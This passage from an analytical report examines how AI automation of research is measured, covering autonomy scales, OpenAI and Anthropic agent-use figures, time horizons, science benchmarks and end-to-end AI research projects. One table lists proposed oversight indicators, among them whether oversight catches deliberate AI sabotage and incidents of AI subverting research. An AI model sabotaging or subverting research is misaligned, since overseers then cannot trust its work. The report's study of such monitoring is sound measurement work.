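| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer watches the charts alone |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The engineer asks what an error message means |
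| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, and a person reviews everything | AI flags unusual measurements, and the engineer checks each one |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction | The engineer points out a fault, and AI finds the cause and writes a repair |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves | AI finds and repairs faults, and asks before restarting the run |
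| 5, autonomous | AI does the task with little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run going for a week by itself |

The scale ranks assistance below automation on a single line. It doesn't capture deskilling, in which a less experienced person takes over a task with AI's help. Averaging the scores can also be misleading. If AI works autonomously on half the tasks and adds nothing to the rest, the average is 2.5. The average is also 2.5 if AI assists with half and collaborates on half, but then a person still has to take part in every task.

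Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and hopes others will replace them with better measurements, such as companies' internal tests. It also suggests sorting AI usage logs by task, which OpenAI did within three months.

### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) covers the coding agents that the company's research staff use. These are AI systems that write code, run it and act on the results, often for hours. OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, into Epoch AI's categories.

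Agent use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January and kept growing, while technical help and run monitoring also increased notably. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output.

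Tokens are a poor measure of planning, though. A decision to abandon a line of research fits in a sentence, whereas the code to test it may run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made half of a team's decisions, planning could still be a tiny share of the tokens they produced. OpenAI's description of the work is better evidence that people were still in charge. At the time of the report, people set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system.

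According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for OpenAI's follow-up report in November criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". When asked about specific ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model, they credited people with them. But they also said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pre-training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. A few useful insights could make a big difference to a model but would barely affect a count of tokens.

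### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It used an AI agent to classify the outcome of each task, and grouped tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty.

The September rates leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, as well as any point on the chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate considerably. If agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100 and clearly fail at 20, their success rate among the judged tasks is 67%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Uncertain outcomes are probably also more common for tasks that are harder to check, which would leave easily checked tasks overrepresented in the rates.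 A classifier can often determine whether a repaired program runs, but it may take months to find out whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

The September report counted a task as successful even if a person had intervened. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60 out of 100 such tasks, they would have done fewer than 30 without help. Many of the successes with help would be closer to "collaborates" or "leads" on Epoch AI's scale than to "autonomous".

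OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often coding agents succeeded without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method, so these numbers do not continue the September series.

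The differences between kinds of task were larger. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but at only 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Task length could explain some of this 54-point gap, if researchers mostly asked for short monitoring tasks and long serving tasks. A breakdown by both kind of task and length would show how much.

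### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI cautioned that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers gave the agents to do. In a hypothetical case, agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and never improve. If 5% of the requests are easy, the overall success rate is 23%:

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of easy requests to about 43%, the rate becomes 46%. Such a shift in requests could in principle account for the whole increase that OpenAI found, though agents very likely improved at least somewhat between March and October.

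The mix of tasks could also have shifted towards harder work. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but three-hour tasks in October may still have been harder than those in March. In that case the increase from 23% to 46% would understate how much the agents had improved.

OpenAI could correct for this by holding the mix of tasks constant, as statisticians do when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. It could calculate the October rate for each kind of task and weight the rates by each kind's share of the March tasks, or it could give a sample of the March requests to the October agents. Neither method would help with kinds of task that nobody delegated in March.

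Headlines can easily omit that researchers chose these tasks. According to the page title of Udinmwen's (2026) TechRadar article, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finish 46% of "multi-hour research tasks". The 46% applies only to tasks of two to four hours that somebody decided to give to an agent. If researchers delegated 10 of 100 tasks and the agents completed nine, the success rate would be 90%, but the agents would have done only 9% of all the tasks.

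A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects more broadly that the fraction of work done by AI is a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. A team with cheap agents may run checks that it would never have paid people to do. The agents' share of all work would then rise even if the researchers still did everything they did before.

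### Anthropic's index of its own research

A measure of all the work, delegated or not, needs a list of that work and a way to weight it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes such a measure, using Epoch AI's scale. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and other documents, and arranged them under 542 headings at several levels, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

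By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work and did none of it autonomously. In one example of leading, reported by The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% are not comparable. OpenAI's figure is the rate at which AI succeeded without help on tasks of a certain length that people had delegated to it. Anthropic's is a share of all the company's AI research and development, and it allows for supervision. At both companies, an AI system did at least some of the judging, so an error common among AI systems could affect both the work and its assessment.

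Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so splitting a task does not by itself change the total. But the result depends on when the company measures that time. Suppose researchers spend 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on planning. An AI system then takes the lead on coding, and supervising it takes them five hours. AI leads 50% of the work if the old hours are used as weights, but 20% (5 hours out of 25) if the new ones are. Using current hours therefore reduces a task's weight just as AI takes it over, and removes the task from the index if it needs no human time at all. Using old hours avoids this, but the weights no longer match how researchers spend their week.

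Neither version measures how much faster research is going. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed that question by looking at the results of research. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Still, the estimate has the advantage of not depending on how anyone divides the work into tasks.

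### Hours of human work as a unit

OpenAI's grouping of tasks by length resembles a rival to the task list that uses an hour of human work as its unit. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. They estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model that was then among the best and is now long out of date.

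To calculate a horizon, METR fits the same kind of curve as Mertens and colleagues. It passes through 50% where α + β log₁₀ *T* equals zero, so the horizon is:

*T*₅₀ = 10^(−α/β)

This unit is appealing because it gives each model one number, which forecasters can plot over time and extrapolate. It also seems to avoid the question of whether a task is the same across fields, because an hour is the same in all of them.

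However, a horizon is informative only if length is a good predictor of success. One way to check is to compare the 50% horizon with the 80% horizon, the length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. The ratio between them depends only on the slope:

*T*₅₀ ÷ *T*₈₀ = 10^(1.39/|β|)

With the slope of −1.08 for METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 19 times as long as the 80% horizon. With the slope of −0.27 for the more varied tasks that Mertens and colleagues used, it would be more than 100,000 times as long, so a model with an 80% horizon of one minute would have a 50% horizon of over two months of continuous work. A forecaster can learn very little from the length of tasks like those about whether AI will succeed. METR also found very different horizons when it compared domains.

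A time horizon measured in hours also doesn't show which tasks an AI system can do. A model could reach a four-hour horizon by being excellent at debugging and bad at choosing experiments, or by being mediocre at both. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks of this kind miss much of the complexity of research. Fine-tuning a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, describes leading agents' poor performance on such work as an unresolved bottleneck. Its argument is hard to express in hours because nobody can say in advance how long an open-ended question will take.

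Success on long tasks is also becoming harder to measure. METR warns on its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that estimates of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

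Human working time is also a problematic measure for science in general because it excludes waiting. The twelve-year Cedar Creek experiment might have taken about as many hours of labour as a large software project.

### Fourteen indicators

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose tracking 14 indicators together, arguing that each has weaknesses that others can make up for. The indicators go well beyond tasks because the researchers also consider whether people can still oversee research that AI carries out.

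| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tests; the same tests for people, AI and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; the computing power needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's output; incidents in which AI subverts research |
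| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; how the company uses its computing power; computing's share of research spending; which actions AI may take without approval |

A task list most needs data on how researchers spend their time, because that data would provide the task weights. Chan and colleagues suggest software that recognises what is on a researcher's screen and sorts it into activities such as debugging, designing experiments and reading papers. It would also record prompting AI systems, reviewing their output and correcting their behaviour, activities that barely existed a few years ago and that a list based on older habits would miss. The software would miss time spent thinking about a problem on a walk, and it might record less time on a task even as the task became more tiring, such as checking AI-written code. Employees may also object to the surveillance.

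Asking staff about high-stakes decisions would help measure AI's role in planning, which token counts capture poorly. For a decision such as launching a large training run, staff would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Chan and colleagues expect these answers to be among the most sensitive for companies because they reveal how management works. The answers may therefore be the least likely to become public.

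Some of the organisational indicators don't require a list of tasks. For example, computing's share of research spending should rise as companies replace labour with AI, though it would also rise if chips became more expensive. Headcount is also hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues note that a company could keep its researchers, or even hire more, for as long as the remaining human tasks slow down everything else.

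OpenAI's reports contain rough versions of several indicators. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in October. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. Neither the agents' runtime nor the respondents' opinions show how much useful research the agents did. OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments, but they had much more computing power.

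Chan and colleagues divide AI research differently from Epoch AI, even though Joe Kwon is an author of both lists. They roughly follow Owen's 2024 report and split the work into finding and prioritising ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They count writing code and collecting data as part of designing an experiment, while Epoch AI puts both under "Build". A company that reported automating "design" could therefore mean two quite different things.

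### Large differences inside one discipline

The success rates of OpenAI's agents on two AI research tasks were 54 percentage points apart. AI research should be one of the easiest fields to describe with a single figure, since the work is digital and OpenAI's researchers share an employer, tools and agents. Among the job families that Mertens and colleagues tested, the highest and lowest rates were 19 points apart. The comparison is rough, because the studies defined success differently and averages over whole job families vary less than rates for single tasks. Still, it supports using tasks as the unit, because a single score for AI research would have hidden most of what OpenAI found.

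Those numbers are for tasks in AI research, and an ecologist has no training runs to monitor or models to serve. The closest equivalent to monitoring a run might be checking plots during a growing season, since both involve watching a long process for problems and correcting them. But a training run continuously produces numerical data on its condition, and an agent can often fix a fault by changing a file, whereas someone in a field may have to notice that deer have got through the fence and then mend it. The 79% for training runs is therefore no basis for predicting how well AI would do at checking plots.

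Epoch AI's rule would also produce a different list for ecology. Noticing the deer and mending the fence would be separate tasks, because cameras and software may do the first long before any robot does the second. AI researchers have no reason to separate those tasks, and ecologists have no reason to separate training from serving. Lists written by this rule for different sciences would therefore be hard to compare.

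## The same task in different fields: what benchmark scores show

To find out whether AI that is good at a task in one field is also good at it in another, researchers have to test the same task in several fields. A few benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems) come close to this.

### A constant gap or a different pattern

Suppose researchers test an AI system in two fields and mark each task out of 100. The table gives invented scores for field A and two possible sets of scores for field B.

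| Task | Field A | Field B, constant gap | Field B, different pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature synthesis | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Experiment design | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Analysis | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 60 |

Field B averages 60 in both cases, so the average can't distinguish them. If B scores ten points lower than A on every task, someone who had tested only literature synthesis in B could correctly predict its other scores by subtracting ten points from A's. If B has a different pattern, they would infer from the same test that the two fields are equally hard, and would predict a score of 60 for experiment design in B when the true score is 20.

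Statisticians call the second kind of difference an interaction between task and field. It is the part of a score that remains after allowing for how hard the task is on average and how hard the field is on average:

interaction = score − task average − field average + overall average

For experiment design in field B, the constant gap gives 50 − 55 − 60 + 65 = 0. The different pattern gives 20 − 40 − 60 + 65 = −15.

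Measuring automation by task can work even if scores differ greatly between fields, as long as the interactions between task and field are small, meaning that a field raises or lowers every task's score by about the same amount. Describing six tasks in ten fields would then take 15 numbers: six task scores for one field and an adjustment for each of the other nine. With large interactions, it would take all 60 scores.

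The answer also depends on whether the gap between fields is measured in points or as a ratio. If AI's success rate falls from 80% in one field to 40% in another on one task, and from 20% to 10% on a second task, the gaps are 40 and 10 points, but the rate halves in both cases. A constant gap in points is also impossible near the ends of the scale, because a field can't score ten points below 5%.

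### SGI-Bench

The closest real equivalent to the invented table comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) introduced SGI-Bench, a set of 1,263 questions in ten fields. More than 100 people with master's degrees or doctorates wrote the questions, using material from working scientists. Each of the benchmark's five kinds of task has its own scoring method.

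| Task | What the AI does | Scoring | Best model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature research | Combines published facts into a number or short phrase | Exact match with the right answer | Gemini 3 Pro, 18.5 |
| Idea generation | Turns a research problem into a plan with steps, data and expected results | AI judges compare it with an expert's plan; software adds further measures | GPT-5, 55.4 |
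| Computational experiment | Writes missing parts of a scientific program | The program must pass all five tests | Gemini 3 Pro, 36.6 |
| Laboratory experiment | Puts actions from a menu in order and fills in details such as temperature | Similarity to a reference procedure | Grok-3, 37.9 |
| Reasoning about results | Answers a question about several images | Multiple choice with at least ten options | Gemini 3 Pro, 41.9 |

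These scores can't show which task AI does best, because the scoring methods differ so much. Literature research looks hardest when only an exact answer counts. But when an AI judge graded the same questions by the share of correct reasoning steps, several systems scored above 50%, and the best reached about 65%.

Comparing fields within a task avoids this problem, since the scoring method stays the same. The next table averages the scores of GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It leaves out laboratory experiments, which have scores for only three fields. It also leaves out ideas, because several models' overall scores are higher than their scores in any single field, so the field scores must be calculated differently from the overall scores.

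| Field | Literature research | Computational experiment | Reasoning about results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 44 | 24 | – |
| Earth science | 22 | 33 | 32 |
| Chemistry | 13 | 8 | 42 |
| Life science | 10 | 36 | 35 |
| Materials science | 9 | 49 | 32 |
| Astronomy | 9 | 40 | 61 |
| Information science | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| Physics | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Neuroscience | 3 | 27 | 41 |
| Energy | 2 | 28 | 38 |

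The difference in scores between tasks appears to depend heavily on the field. In mathematics, the models scored 20 points higher on literature research than on computational experiments, while in materials science they scored about 40 points lower on literature research.

However, many of these scores rest on very few questions. It appears from the percentages that chemistry had only five computational experiments, so one more success would have raised a model's score by 20 points. Energy had ten questions for each of the three tasks. A rough calculation suggests that, outside mathematics, the gaps between task scores differ from field to field by little more than chance would produce in samples this small. SGI-Bench is reasonable evidence that mathematics has its own pattern, but it has too few questions to show whether the other nine fields do.

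The "literature research" questions in mathematics may have required more calculation and less searching than those in other fields, which could explain why mathematics stands out. The models did worst on questions about data and properties, where the answer often depends on details scattered across several papers.

The way the researchers chose questions also affects comparisons between fields. They tested each question on six strong models and removed it if more than half of the models answered it correctly. Suppose AI can answer 90% of analysis questions in one field and 10% in another. After this filter, both sets would consist mostly of questions that AI gets wrong, and the two fields would look much more alike than they are. Because the scores cover only the questions left after the easy ones were removed, they are a poor guide to how much of a field's work AI can do.

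Newer models score higher on SGI-Bench. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), also from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists overall scores of 52.4 for GLM-5.2, 49.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.8 for GPT-5.5, whereas the best score in 2025 was 33.8. The paper classes the benchmark as a test of agents, so these models may have used tools that the 2025 models didn't have. It also gives only one total per model, and the totals don't show whether AI improved evenly or mostly on a few tasks in a few fields.

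### FrontierScience

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a benchmark covering physics, chemistry and biology. Its Olympiad track has 100 short-answer questions, which former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads designed to be at least as hard as the competitions. Its Research track has 60 longer problems that a scientist might meet during a project. Doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote these problems, each with a ten-point marking scheme.

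GPT-5 marked the answers on both tracks. On the Research track, an answer counted as correct if it earned at least seven points. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, got 77% of the Olympiad questions right and 25% of the Research problems. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra set records on several science evaluations, so the 25% is probably out of date.

The 52-point difference suggests that AI was much better at self-contained puzzles than at research problems, but part of the difference comes from the marking. A model that earned six points on every Research problem would earn 60% of the available points but score 0%. OpenAI also discarded some questions that its own models had answered correctly, and SGI-Bench was filtered in the same way using a wider range of models. If OpenAI discarded more questions from one track than from the other, that would change the gap between them.

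OpenAI's announcement combines the three sciences into one score per track, so it can't show whether the gap between tracks is the same in each science. A breakdown by science would not help much, because if the 60 Research problems are evenly divided, each science has only 20, and one more correct answer would raise its score by five points.

It would also be hard to know whether the three sciences' problems were equally difficult. A sample chemistry problem concerns phthalocyanines, a family of dyes, and one of its ten points is for explaining how the size of a charged atom affects a reaction. No biology problem could have the same marking scheme. If AI scored 30% in chemistry and 20% in biology, that could mean biology is harder for AI or that the biologists wrote harder questions.

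Comparing AI with human experts in the same field would help to separate these explanations. On GPQA, an older benchmark, experts averaged 70%, while GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. But when the average score is that high, no field can score much above it, and the test largely stops showing differences between fields.

### Holding the task constant

Other studies keep the task fixed and vary only the scientific field. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four AI agents tried to improve machine-learning models on 20 scientific benchmarks, including ones on chemical mixtures, Mars and tree identification. The researchers measured how much each agent improved on an existing model's result.

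Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest average improvement, 10.4%, but without two results that it improved by 64.4% and 46.4%, its average would have been about 5.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly lower average, 9.6%, but was the best agent on nine benchmarks, compared with six for Opus. Codex, running GPT-5.4, had the lowest average but did well at identifying molecules from their mass spectra. An agent's average was therefore a poor guide to its performance in any particular science, even though the task was nominally the same in all of them.

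The size of an improvement also depends on the starting point. There may be little left to gain on a model that scientists have spent years refining, and much more on a careless first attempt. A large gain may therefore be due more to a weak starting model than to the science. But this affects all four agents equally, so it doesn't explain why different agents did best on different benchmarks.

A gap in scores between fields can appear or disappear depending on who writes the questions. *AutoSciBench* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents answered questions by analysing data files from three scientific domains. People wrote some of the questions, and two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote others.

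Claude Opus 5 scored 94% in one domain and 98% in another on questions written by humans. The gap was also about four points on GPT-5.6 Sol's questions, but it was 17 points on Claude Opus 4.8's, because the score in the harder domain fell to 73%. In clinical imaging, the third domain, Claude Opus 5 scored ten points higher than in the harder domain on Claude Opus 4.8's questions and three points lower on GPT-5.6 Sol's. Using only one set of questions could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which domain was harder for AI.

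### Task lengths in different domains

A forecaster may care more about whether AI is improving at the same rate in different fields than about whether it scores the same in them today. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) examined this by comparing AI's 50% time horizons on benchmarks from several domains.

METR estimated horizons of about 50 to more than 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving doubled more slowly, about every 20 months. METR warned that the data for many of these benchmarks were weaker than for its software tasks, so any single estimate was quite uncertain.

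If two domains improve at the same rate, the gap between them is a constant delay. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is five to seven doublings behind, or roughly two years at one doubling every four months. A forecaster could then estimate the date for computer use by adding two years to the date for programming, the kind of simple adjustment that a task count needs. This doesn't work for self-driving, which improves more slowly and so falls further behind every year.

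METR's comparison is only indirect evidence about research fields, because its domains differ in task as well as subject. Answering a science question and clicking through a website are different activities, so the 40-fold gap can't show how AI performance on the same activity varies between fields such as chemistry and ecology. Repeating the comparison with current models would require longer tasks.

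### Ideas, designs and papers in AI research

Tests within a single discipline can show how stable a task score is when the field stays the same. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, from November 2026, used 152 papers presented as talks at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its evaluation method, AutoHRS, tests idea generation, experiment design and writing separately, with correct inputs for each.

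For idea generation, the AI system received earlier papers and a broad research direction, such as "agent safety". At every stage, an AI judge compared the system's output with a checklist of elements from the human work. An element earned one point if present and half a point if partly present.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.36 for experiment design and 0.65 for writing. For ideas, it scored 0.29 even when only its best idea for each paper counted, and 0.15 on average across all its ideas. Most of the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its training data ended before the papers came out. A current model might score higher, but its training data could include the papers.

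AutoHRS measures how closely AI's choices resemble those of the human researchers, rather than how good those choices are. A better experiment than the original would lose points if it used different data. The system also gets more help at some stages than at others. When it writes the paper, the findings it has received already contain much of what the checklist covers, but when it proposes ideas, it has to supply almost everything itself. In the study, a narrower research direction raised the score for ideas, so some of the difference between 0.29 and 0.65 probably comes from how much the system was given at each stage.

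The scores for ideas also varied with the type of paper. They averaged 0.49 for empirical analyses, 0.32 for papers that proposed a new method and 0.18 for papers that introduced a benchmark. These averages are uncertain because there were only 20 papers of each type. But the gap of 0.31 between the highest and lowest is almost as large as the gap between the scores for ideas and writing, even though all the papers came from one conference and were scored the same way. "Idea generation" may therefore be too broad to treat as a single task, even within machine learning.

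Across fields, AI systems also seem better at identifying a research problem than at finding a method for it. In AutoHRS, the AI system's best ideas fully matched 42% of the checklist elements for the problem but only 12% of those for the method. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a similar weakness in more than 90,000 AI proposals from four areas of AI research. The AI systems were better at finding the directions a research community works on than at turning them into concrete approaches. When experts rated proposals without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals fell furthest behind human papers on expected success.

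SGI-Bench found much the same in ten sciences. GPT-5's ideas scored 76 for novelty but 19 for feasibility, and no model's feasibility score exceeded 23. Proposals often named data without a plan for obtaining or preparing them, or a technique without its details. The feasibility score partly measures similarity to an expert's plan, so a plan can also score low merely because it differs. But the expert ratings in *IdeaTaste* don't depend on similarity, and they show a similar weakness. This suggests that an improvement in turning ideas into workable plans could help many fields at once, even if scores differ between them.

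### Judging research proposals

Choosing between ideas is a separate task from producing them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals individually, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

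Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and the removal of less confident judgements. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The benchmark therefore consists of unusually clear choices, and AI's performance on closer ones, where a second opinion would be most useful, remains unknown.

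In the August test, Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, the best result of any model. Most other models scored close to chance. The test used 92 pairs of proposals, so each result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test on newer models in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of the newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, although it was among the best models available at other work.

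Fable 5's accuracy also depended on which proposals the researchers paired. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Its overall accuracy of 60% therefore implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, in such pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. A single score for judging proposals might therefore mislead either a funder comparing applications to one call or a laboratory director choosing between unrelated projects.

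### Tasks that are easy to score

Benchmarks tend to test work that is easy to mark. SGI-Bench limits literature research to questions with short, unique answers. It tests plans for carrying out an idea rather than open-ended hypotheses, because judging hypotheses would have required too many experts. In its laboratory tasks, the AI only writes a procedure, which nobody carries out. FrontierScience also leaves out generating new hypotheses and working with physical equipment.

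These choices can make fields look more alike than they are. A test like SGI-Bench could ask an AI system to order the steps of the Cedar Creek experiment, from sowing to mowing to counting plants, or the steps of a chemical synthesis. AI might do equally well on both, but the scores would not reflect the difficulty of telling one seedling from another in a muddy field or of keeping air out of a flask. Leaving out this physical work overstates AI's ability more in fields whose hardest work is physical than in fields whose hardest work is done on a computer.

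A better test would give the same kinds of task to AI and to experts in every field, with one scoring method for each task and no filter that removes questions AI answers easily. The experts' scores would show whether one field's questions were simply harder. The test would also have to be much larger than today's benchmarks. Asking 100 questions for each of six tasks in ten fields would take 6,000 questions, almost five times as many as SGI-Bench has. Even then, if AI got about half the questions right, a comparison of two tasks in two fields would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

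## Whole projects run by AI: what separate task scores leave out

Even a large test of every task in every field would not show how often AI could complete a whole project. Suppose an AI system does each of the six research tasks correctly 90% of the time. If success at one task is independent of success at the others, all six go right in only 53% of projects:

0.9⁶ = 0.53

A system that succeeds at each task 80% of the time would complete 26% of projects. To complete 90% of projects, it would have to succeed at each task more than 98% of the time.

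An AI system can do worse on a task in a real project than on the same task tested separately, because errors carry over from earlier tasks. Stage-wise tests such as AutoHRS give the system correct inputs for each task, but in a real project it has to work with its own earlier output. An experiment plan might be good enough to pass a test and still leave out a detail that the code depends on. The system might then, for example, write working code 90% of the time from correct plans and 70% of the time from its own.

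Real projects can also do better, because later work may expose earlier mistakes. Suppose the system notices 80% of its failures and retries each of those once, again with a 90% chance of success. Each task then succeeds 97.2% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9), and 84% of projects succeed.

Failures may also cluster. If the system fails every task on the same difficult projects, 90% of projects still succeed, but if no project has more than one failure, only 40% do. Finding where a system falls in that range requires testing it end to end on whole projects.

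### Most of the steps, few of the experiments

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 AI agents on a collection of more than 2,400 research problems, including two sets of 40 whole projects in computer science. In each project, the agent receives an idea, then has to design the experiment, write and run the code, analyse the results and deliver a report. An AI judge checks the report, code and data against a list of required steps.

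The best agents completed about 70% of the steps but almost never a whole experiment. Bragg and colleagues explain this with the same multiplication. An experiment has about ten steps, and 0.7¹⁰ is about 3%. The highest rate of whole experiments completed was 5%, or two projects out of 40. With so few successes, the closeness of the two percentages is weak evidence that steps fail independently.

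In September, Li, Yang and colleagues ran their own system on the harder set and reported the results in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026). The system met 416 of 507 requirements (82%) and met every requirement in four of the 40 projects (10%). The best earlier agents had fully completed about 3% of this set. With an average of 12.7 requirements per project, the formula predicts that about 8% of projects, or three of 40, would be complete if failures were independent. The prediction was close again, although errors spread in some projects and the system repaired them in others.

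In a project on extracting information from several documents, the system failed to obtain a dataset and also missed the significance tests and cross-validation. Li and colleagues call this a cascade because those checks depend on the data. In a project on the factual accuracy of summaries, the system went into repair 25 times and eventually met all 16 requirements. Across 40 projects, the effects of such cascades and repairs may partly cancel out.

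The next table applies the formula to projects with 12.7 requirements.

| Success rate per requirement | Expected share of complete projects |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1% |
| 82% | 8% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 95% | 52% |
| 99% | 88% |

Someone who tracked only complete projects would see almost no progress until the success rate per requirement passed 70%, and then very fast progress. Tracking only requirements could make the work look nearly finished at an 82% success rate.

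Project length also brings back differences between fields. By the formula, at 95% per step, a ten-step project succeeds 60% of the time and a 40-step project 13% of the time. AI could therefore have identical scores on every step in two fields and still complete a much larger share of projects in the field where they are shorter.

Full completion is a harsh standard, though. The requirements that the system missed in the most projects were for repeated runs and statistical support. A finding without a repeated run is less certain but still has some value. Marking errors also compound across a project's requirements. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of requirements, a perfect system would appear to complete only 77% of these projects.

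These projects also came with a hypothesis, a list of comparisons and a way to measure the result, so the AI never had to decide what was worth studying.

### Four systems and the people around them

Other AI systems have worked on questions that nobody had set as a test. The AI Scientist does machine-learning research (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). A system from Explore Science, an Australian company, ran psychology research with human participants (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, *Closing the empirical loop*, 2025). FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin to look for new uses of existing drugs (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). Kosmos searches datasets from many fields for discoveries (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025).

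| System | What AI did | What people did | How people judged the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Ideas, literature search, code, experiments, analysis, writing | Set the theme; chose among ideas, experiments and drafts | Blind peer review at a workshop |
| Explore Science's system | Hypotheses, design, recruitment settings, analysis, figures, writing | Supplied the psychological tests; obtained ethics approval; launched and monitored the study; chose final figures | Expert review of the papers |
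| Robin | Literature search, hypotheses, choice of laboratory test, analysis | Chose the disease; ran the experiments; wrote instructions for the analysis | Laboratory results, with a human analysis of the same data |
| Kosmos | Literature search, hypotheses, analysis, reports | Collected and prepared the data; set the objective; interpreted the findings | Expert checks of individual statements |

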